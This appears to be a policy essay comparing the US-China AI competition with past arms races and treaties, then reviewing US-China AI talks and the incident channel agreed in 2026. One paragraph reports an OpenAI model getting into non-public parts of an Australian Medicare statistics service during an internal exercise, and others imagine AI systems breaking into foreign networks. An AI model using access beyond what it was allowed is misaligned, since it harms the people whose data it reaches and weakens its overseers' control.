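In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists carried on with a modest reactor programme. The Americans didn't know this when they started the Manhattan Project the same year, and they spent about $2 billion on it.

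In late 1944 an American intelligence team in newly captured Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and three months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

The Manhattan Project is the best precedent for the sceptics' worry that the United States may be racing a rival that isn't racing back. It also supports Kuiken's view that a government can't wait for proof, since in 1942 the Americans had no safe way to find out that Germany wasn't racing them. Their later decision to continue is easier to criticise. When they learned this, the project had a huge staff and a new use for the bomb, and hardly anyone proposed stopping. An AI programme that began as insurance against China could be just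 as hard to end. But Americans can study Chinese models and research papers, so they know far more about Chinese AI today than they knew about German physics in 1942.

The project also shows that secrecy can fail, and can even reveal what it is meant to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which deal with this period. Szilard tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing their work on fission, and one of these studies calls his success limited or ambiguous. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals no longer mentioned fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

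Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz includes, concludes that the key ideas of an AI project would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Rivals would stay close behind, so a laboratory that put off its safety work until just before it had a powerful system would have very little time to do it. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to use a long lead for safety work at the end.

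### The Baruch Plan and the missile gap

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a cheater. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and inspections to come later. The plan failed within months, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

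Hatz finds that scholars mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival won't accept an AI agreement that locks in another country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

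Aschenbrenner's offer to China is structured much like Baruch's to the Soviet Union. The United States would win the race and then share the benefits, on terms only it could enforce. Stalin preferred to build his own bomb, and he had less to fear from a few American bombs than China would have from superintelligence.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find some hope in the years between 1944 and 1951, when leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive, including giving the most powerful weapon in history to an international body. Hatz thinks this precedent makes it easier to discuss equally bold plans for AI. But those plans failed even though Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do. No comparable event has shown how dangerous AI could be, and governments disagree about the danger.

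By the late 1950s the United States was afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union. The Soviets launched the first satellite in October 1957, and American forecasts soon predicted that they would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

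The missile gap resembles today's AI debate more closely than the Manhattan Project does. It involved two real competitors, poor information and politicians who gained from a frightening estimate. The United States used photographs of launch sites to settle the question of who was ahead within a year or so, but photographs of data centres would reveal much less about a rival's AI.

The two superpowers may also have reacted to each other less than the popular story suggests. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the best-informed studies of the Cold War found no tight link between what one side built and what the other built next. This supports the essay's main claim, that the United States isn't the main cause of China's and Russia's present nuclear build-ups, which may explain the emphasis on it. But the Minuteman decision fits the argument. If domestic politics and the armed forces'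 own plans partly drove the missile race, reassuring a rival would have slowed it less than the spiral model implies.

### The treaties that followed

The first lasting limits on nuclear weapons came after the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war in October 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following August they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from far away. They couldn't agree on underground tests. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviets offered three. So testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

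The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited nuclear weapons to the five countries that had already tested them. The other signatories promised not to build any, and in return got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw that more nuclear states would make things worse. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar deal on AI until those powers agree on what "AI stability" would look like.

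In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a freeze on the number of missile launchers and a treaty limiting missile defences. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite instead of sending inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A satellite could count silos without revealing much about how to defeat the missiles inside. Inspections could have exposed such weaknesses, a risk that *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as an obstacle to arms control.

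But the freeze covered only launchers, not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on AI computing power could fail in the same way if developers put their effort into better algorithms.

### What scholars make of the nuclear analogy

Most of the scholars in Hatz's review reject calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because, as Scharre argues, AI is a general-purpose technology, but they accept that military uses of AI could produce one. They also mostly reject directly copying the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and it monitors uranium and plutonium, which are much easier to track than software.

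Proposals for AI treaties usually focus on advanced chips, as nuclear treaties do on uranium, because few factories can make them. Sastry and colleagues defend this approach but note that chips give off no radiation that would reveal them, and that publishing a trained model for anyone to copy has no nuclear equivalent. Baker is more optimistic, arguing that checking an AI treaty could be about as hard as checking nuclear ones, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

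Nuclear history also gives only limited hope that rivals will share safety techniques. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links. But in another of the reviewed studies, Jeffrey Ding finds that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. A method for controlling an advanced AI system would probably be complex enough to raise the same difficulty.

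Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons against critics who say the two are too different. Hatz argues that scholars can borrow ideas such as deterrence without assuming that the technologies are alike, and that learning a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful too. That seems right, though it makes the comparison better for ruling policies out than for showing that one would succeed. The nuclear age also happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its features kept the peace.

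The role of private companies may be the most important difference between AI and nuclear arms control. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, so when Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to stop testing in the air, no company could test a bomb without them. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states can design rules.

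### The dreadnoughts

Writers on AI use the naval race between Britain and Germany less than the Cold War, although the naval race took place in a multipolar world and the Cold War did not. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) is an exception. It points out that the naval race was only one part of a wider multipolar order, and suggests that a two-country AI race might also leave room for other powers. Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, applies the case to the American and Chinese fleets, which are a closer parallel than AI.

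Germany began to build a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. It wanted two big ships for every three British ones, according to Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online). That would be too few to win control of the seas, but German planners hoped it would be enough to make Britain treat Germany as an equal. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and much more heavily armed than any earlier battleship. It made every navy's older battleships obsolete, including Britain's, and the two countries started again from almost nothing.

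| Big warships, finished or being built | Britain | Germany | Germany as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904, older battleships | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| 1914, dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (Bönker) | 45 | 26 | 58% |
| 1914, dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (Brose) | 37 | 26 | 70% |

The 1904 figures and the lower British count for 1914 come from another historian, Eric Dorn Brose, in 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. On either count, the ratio between the two navies was roughly the same after ten years of very expensive building. Britain could afford the building more easily because it taxed incomes and wealth, while the German government had to borrow for half of its new dreadnoughts and also pay for a huge army. In 1913 Britain spent twice as much on its navy as Germany did.

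People could count battleships in a shipyard, but the British still panicked in 1909. They suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and ordered many ships in response. Germans meanwhile feared a surprise British attack. Navy leagues, shipbuilders and newspapers kept the public stirred up, much as AI companies now warn Congress about China.

Britain and Germany tried to stop their naval race. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks with the emperor, the chancellor and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl, 2014) traces the German side of the initiative to Albert Ballin, the head of a Hamburg shipping line. Germany would slow its shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused because its neutrality would leave Germany free to defeat France and Russia.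 Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, since Tirpitz could block any deal and Britain only wanted a cheaper way to stay ahead.

An agreement between two countries can fail because its terms affect others. Britain and Germany might have agreed on a number of ships, but their talks failed because Germany wanted a concession in exchange that affected France and Russia. A deal on AI computing power could fail in the same way if China wanted concessions over Taiwan in return.

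Historians disagree about whether the naval race caused the war. Bönker says the race did not lead to the decision for war in 1914, because Britain had already won it and diplomats had learned to work around it. But he thinks it created the hostility that made peaceful diplomacy harder, and that losing it added to German leaders' panic about their country's future. Brose argues that the race contributed more directly. Britain entered the war partly because it feared what Germany would do at sea after beating France. Britain also seized two dreadnoughts that its yards had just finished for Turkey, which helped push Turkey to Germany's side. On this account, the naval race helped turn a European war into a world war, even though it was only one part of a multipolar order.

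The race on land probably did more damage. In June 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army 45 percent by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, already wanted war while Germany could still win, and said, "the sooner, the better for us." After the war the former chancellor admitted that it had been, in a way, a preventive war. Generals had told him that Germany could fight in 1914 without losing but not two years later.

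Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 is the strongest historical support for Katzke and Futerman's fear that a country about to fall behind will attack. Russia's military programme was public, slow and far from complete, yet Germany's leaders still thought they had to act. A leader who expected a rival to have superintelligence in two years might reason as Moltke, the German chief of staff, did. But Moltke believed he could win, whereas no American or Chinese general can expect to win a war against the other country, because both have nuclear weapons.

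### Five navies and a ratio

After the First World War, the victors began an arms race with each other. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battleships when the Washington Conference opened on 12 November 1921 (*The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, The National Interest). The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, and naming the British and Japanese ships that should be scrapped too.

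The treaty of February 1922 set a total tonnage for each country's battleships and battle cruisers.

| Country | Tons allowed | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan accepted the smaller fleet partly because its navy minister knew that it could not win a building race against the American economy. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so a Japanese navy 60 percent the size of either of theirs would be safe near home. American code-breakers had also read the cables telling Japan's delegates the lowest ratio they could accept, and the Americans held out for it.

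The treaty ended the battleship race for more than a decade, but competition moved to cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers were also heavier than their governments admitted. A second treaty, in 1930, limited cruisers too. By then Japanese officers resented the ratio as an insult. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was withdrawing, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

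R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats Japan's exit from the naval treaty as a reason not to sign binding limits on AI. It argues that the other navies had spent years designing their fleets around rules that Japan then dropped, which gave the advantage to the country most willing to leave. This is partly true, since the United States could have outbuilt Japan in the 1920s and the treaty held it back. But the American navy was still below its treaty limits when Japan gave notice, because Congress had not paid for the ships, and it might not have paid for more without a treaty. Japan also left publicly, and the others had two years to prepare.

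*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) draws on the same treaty for lessons about nuclear competition between the United States, Russia and China. The treaty is the best evidence that several powers can accept unequal limits on their arms. It also suggests that the weaker powers want security in exchange, as Japan did in its own waters. If the United States wanted China to accept fewer chips, it would have to offer something comparable.

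The R Street Institute objects that AI has no measure comparable to ship tonnage, since the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its abilities. Computing power is probably the closest equivalent, but it is a worse measure than tonnage because algorithms keep improving.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. Many governments thought germs made poor weapons anyway. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the treaty.

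The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and foreigners could not prove otherwise. The West learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

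Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international controls on AI because American companies would have to obey them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and with Soviet arms control. R Street Institute argues that secret cheating in the biological programme did more harm than Japan's open exit, because the countries that kept the treaty had no warning.

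The Soviet record is more mixed than this suggests. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down. It hid its biological weapons programme for almost 20 years but could not hide a building that large. The success of a treaty on AI would therefore depend at least as much on what it limited as on who signed it.

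Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. The lack of inspections also meant that the United States could not prove it was keeping its promise, and Soviet scientists used the supposed American programme to justify their own.

AI resembles biology in that the same laboratory can do peaceful or military work. But a vaccine factory can grow anthrax without looking any different, while a data centre for training leading models is, for now, large and hard to hide. If small clusters become enough to train such models, an AI treaty will be increasingly hard to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention.

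### The space race

The White House's AI plan compares AI to the space race, which the United States won. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, objects that AI development has no clear finish line like the Moon landing, and that AI affects the whole economy, while the space race mainly affected aerospace and telecommunications. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that the United States and China are following different paths to leadership in AI.

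The comparison works better for prestige. A study by Barnhart in Hatz's review argues that prestige did much to drive the space race and may do the same for AI, as it seems to in some sovereign AI programmes.

The United States and the Soviet Union also began to cooperate in space before either had won the race to the Moon. In 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, which never happened. In January 1967, two and a half years before the Moon landing, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids countries to claim the Moon. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, after engineers had met for years to design a docking system that fitted both.

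These agreements required little sacrifice. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, so neither side gave up a weapon it badly wanted. The Soviet Union also used a loophole to deploy a missile that went into orbit but came down before completing a full circle. The joint mission used spacecraft rather than missiles, and by then the race to the Moon was over. The space race shows that rivals can rule out some dangerous uses of a technology while still competing to lead in it, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would agree to slow down.

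### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, tried to measure how often arms races end in war, which individual cases can't show. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), he looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each, he estimated how fast the two countries' arms spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates. A high result was supposed to mean that both had been arming quickly. He found that 82 percent of disputes after an arms race became wars, compared with 4 percent of the others.

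Critics found two large problems with Wallace's index. It multiplies the growth rates of the two countries' military spending, so it is 100 if both increase their spending by 10 percent a year, but also if one increases it by 25 percent and the other by 4, which is closer to a one-sided build-up. Wallace also counted each pair of countries separately. A war between two alliances of three states contains nine pairs of enemies, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence.

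Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) corrected for these problems, and the link almost disappeared. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars had no build-up before them.

| Study | Disputes after a mutual build-up that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
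| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's difference could easily be chance, since it rests on three wars. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes, and found a link every time. The table shows one of these tests. Leaving out the pairs of countries whose disputes were part of the world wars changed the result little. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

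Disputes after a build-up seem to have been about three times as likely to end in war, though most of them still did not. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that the link between build-ups and war could be direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that want the same province will probably buy weapons and may well fight over it, but the weapons need not be the cause.

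Sample's later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), is more relevant to the United States and China. It found that after the Second World War mutual build-ups no longer led to war between major states. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but there have been few such disputes to learn from. It also found that territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all circumstances. The dispute over Taiwan is territorial, and may be a greater danger than the AI race itself.

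The newest study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), points to the opposite conclusion from Wallace's. It used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found no sign that higher military spending makes conflict more likely in the short run. A 12 percent increase in spending was associated with a 2 percent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. That is only about half a percentage point, since countries in the data were in conflict about 26 percent of the time. The likelihood fell more for democracies and rose slightly for autocracies.

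Those results come mostly from civil wars. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, military spending had no clear effect on direct conflict between them, though it seemed to reduce conflict when the definition of conflict included support for each other's enemies. They measured spending whether or not a rival was also arming, so they did not test arms races specifically.

None of these studies would detect the main dangers of an AI race. They count military budgets, but private companies pay for most AI. They also count wars, so a race that led to a system nobody could control, but not to war, would be recorded as peaceful.

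### What the successful limits had in common

Ambitious limits on arms have been rare. Coe and Dalton (2023) find broad efforts to restrict arming only among the major powers between the world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. The few limits that held for a decade or more suggest that some conditions help, though none was enough alone. For example, battleships were easy to count, but Japan still renounced the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934 because its government no longer wanted it.

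| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt | How AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible objects | Battleships; missile silos | Biological weapons | Fair for chips and big data centres, poor for algorithms and copied models |
| Rough parity, or something in return for accepting less | SALT; Japan's security in the western Pacific | Baruch Plan | Poor in chips, better in models |
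| Shared fear of a bad outcome | Test ban after the Cuban crisis | Germany in 1914, which feared decline more than war | Mixed: many experts are afraid, but American leaders seem to fear losing more |
| Little gain from a quick breach | Large nuclear arsenals on both sides | Baruch Plan, when one secret bomb would have mattered | Fair for ordinary AI, very poor if an intelligence explosion is possible |
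| Low cost of giving the thing up | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Dreadnoughts before 1914 | Poor for general models, better for a few military uses |
| Government control of the technology | Warships and nuclear weapons | No clear case among these | Poor, since private companies lead |

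## What the United States, China and others have agreed so far

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Bessent, their leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither country had promised to limit how much AI it builds, trains or deploys.

Agreements like these differ in how much they ask of a government, and four grades are enough to compare them:

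- Talks, in which officials exchange views. Either side can walk away at no cost.
- Warning channels, through which each government tells the other about dangerous events. This means revealing something, and sometimes something embarrassing.
- Shared norms, where both governments publicly accept the same rule but have no way to check that the other keeps it.
- Verified limits, where both give up something they could otherwise have, and each can check on the other.

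Governments don't have to take these steps in order. In the trust game, a government holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. Talks, warnings and norms can raise that confidence to the extent that the government believes what it hears, while a verified limit gives it evidence besides its rival's word.

| Date | Step between the United States and China | Grade |
|---|---|---|
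| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi state that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Shared norm |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Talks, plus a warning channel on paper |
| November 2026 | Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement in major military decisions | Shared norm, if China confirms it |

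### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments stated in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

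They gave up very little by accepting this norm. The United States had already adopted it as policy in 2022, and few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also doesn't cover what happens before the decision. An AI system could still interpret the radar data, judge whether an attack had begun and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to choose might simply accept its advice. Neither country can check the other's promise, because inspectors would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among a state's best-guarded secrets.

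In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, the White House announced that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. It is unclear what the leaders had agreed about AI by then. When Trump said in July that he and Xi would discuss it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, answered that China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" they had already reached. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) does not quote him on what that consensus was.

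### Two accounts of the September deal

*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an unofficial network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts had already been discussing the dangers of AI and how to respond to them. Officials then discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the US team. Having a finance official in charge may help the talks, because he and his counterparts already meet often, but a quarrel about tariffs could also interrupt them.

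Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two governments have described this deal, and the Shenzhen meeting that followed it, in different terms.

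| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Work of the dialogue | Testing models before release; keeping human judgment in command | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Military decisions, November | Humans must always take part in major ones | No mention |
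| Safety, November | "Minimum guardrails", not defined | Communication and coordination to keep AI under human control |

According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change Trump favours. But China's list of outcomes, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout. In November, Xinhua's Korean-language account, *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), described Trump as talking about superintelligence and Xi as talking about AI. China seems to treat "super intelligence" as Trump's own term.

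The difference may only reflect a preference in wording, since American officials use "super intelligence" (SI) for AI of any ability. It could still cause trouble in a crisis. If an old targeting program malfunctioned, Chinese officials might expect a warning about an AI incident, while American officials might decide that the program was too simple to count as SI.

The American side also expressed reservations about the deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was more positive. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports him saying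 that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. It is easier for China to welcome the dialogue because it is behind in AI, and any resulting restraint would limit the United States more.

Two other items on the same list of outcomes may prove more useful than the dialogue. The American and Chinese armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two presidents also endorsed extending the deal their negotiators reached in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, which included suspending China's widest rare-earth controls and the American rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms. That suspension is the closest the two countries have come to a verified limit, because each gave something up and can tell from its own companies' orders whether the other is complying. But it limits only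 how they use trade against each other, not the AI they build.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent had set out his hopes for the meeting in a speech nine days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

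At his summit with Xi, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant.

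Bessent announced the most substantial result, an agreement on military decisions, in a television interview the next day and called it one of the trip's major achievements. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later repeated this version.

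A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a single target, but a rule about major operations would let a general approve an attack and then leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets. The Pentagon could spend its entire 2027 drone request without breaking the second rule. On that narrower reading, the United States promised roughly what it already did, because American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, when Scharre's team drafted it.

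China has not described the agreement in the same way. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither this account nor the longer Korean one mentions military decisions. This matters because a norm works by making a government look bad when it breaks its word, and China has not publicly given its word on this agreement. In Lima, both governments had published the promise. Xi may still have agreed in private, and his phrase is broad enough to include weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

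The Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China on 16 November, three days before the summit. China went ahead with the summit anyway, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI.

A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Lenta.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином* (2026). Officials have left mostly trade issues for Miami, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. The wider summit is unlikely to do much about AI, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern it. Citing unnamed sources, Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington has cut back the group's agenda. Anything new on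 AI will probably come from the two leaders' private meeting.

### What is missing

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two countries have agreed on, but nearly all the details are still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents each side must report, or what either should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

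The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971 by promising to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. They also promised to report unidentified objects that their missile warning systems detected, if these might also risk war. Officers on duty could at least compare an event with that description. AI incidents are harder to describe in advance. They might include a model breaking into a foreign network during a test, the theft of a model, or a drone crossing a border, and some of these happen too often for two governments to call each other every time.

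A warning also has to be believable. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI system inside a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. The American government then calls to say it was an accident. If it would make the same call after every real attack, the chance of an accident is still 50 percent. If it would lie after only one attack in five, the chance rises to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83 percent. The channel is therefore more useful if the caller can support its account, for example with records of what the system did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way.

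Once Washington and Beijing expect a call from each other after every AI accident, silence could become dangerous too, because officials who find an intrusion and hear nothing will suspect an attack. But private companies run the leading models, and a government can't warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would need rules requiring companies to report accidents to their own governments much sooner.

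The published terms don't provide for enforcement, so a government that hides an incident faces no penalty beyond the other government's anger if the other finds out. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development. This is consistent with Bessent's view that agreements are welcome as long as the United States stays ahead.

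### The wider bodies

Other governments have set up several forums on AI since 2023. The United States has limited its involvement in most of them, and none has the authority to dictate which AI systems a great power builds.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, no more than two from any country | Publishes assessments, but can't prescribe policy | Talks |
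| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Holds yearly meetings, with no power to bind anyone | Talks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries at its launch in Shanghai | Promotes training, cooperation and common standards | Talks |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Over 120 countries, including the United States, China and Russia | Can propose rules, but only by consensus | Talks |
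| Military AI summits | Any government that wishes to sign | Issue non-binding declarations | Shared norms among those who sign |

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and restricted both to civilian AI. The panel is meant to give governments a shared account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. That could help in a trust game, where countries find it easier to hold back together if they see the same danger. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so its government may give their findings little weight.

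Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. It offers developing countries help they want, but it is much less likely to restrain the leading powers, because the United States is hostile to global governance of AI and would be very unlikely to accept it from a body based in Shanghai.

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so any one of the main military powers can block a new rule, even though most other countries want one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three, and a year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. China says it would support a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started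 and that meet several other conditions, so the ban would cover hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy.

The military AI summits show most clearly that the great powers become less willing to endorse a text as it becomes more specific. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the next year, the United States supported a more detailed document and China did not. In February 2026, in the Spanish city of A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China did not. A change of American government explains part of this shift, but China had already withdrawn its support before that change.

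### First steps or cheap gestures

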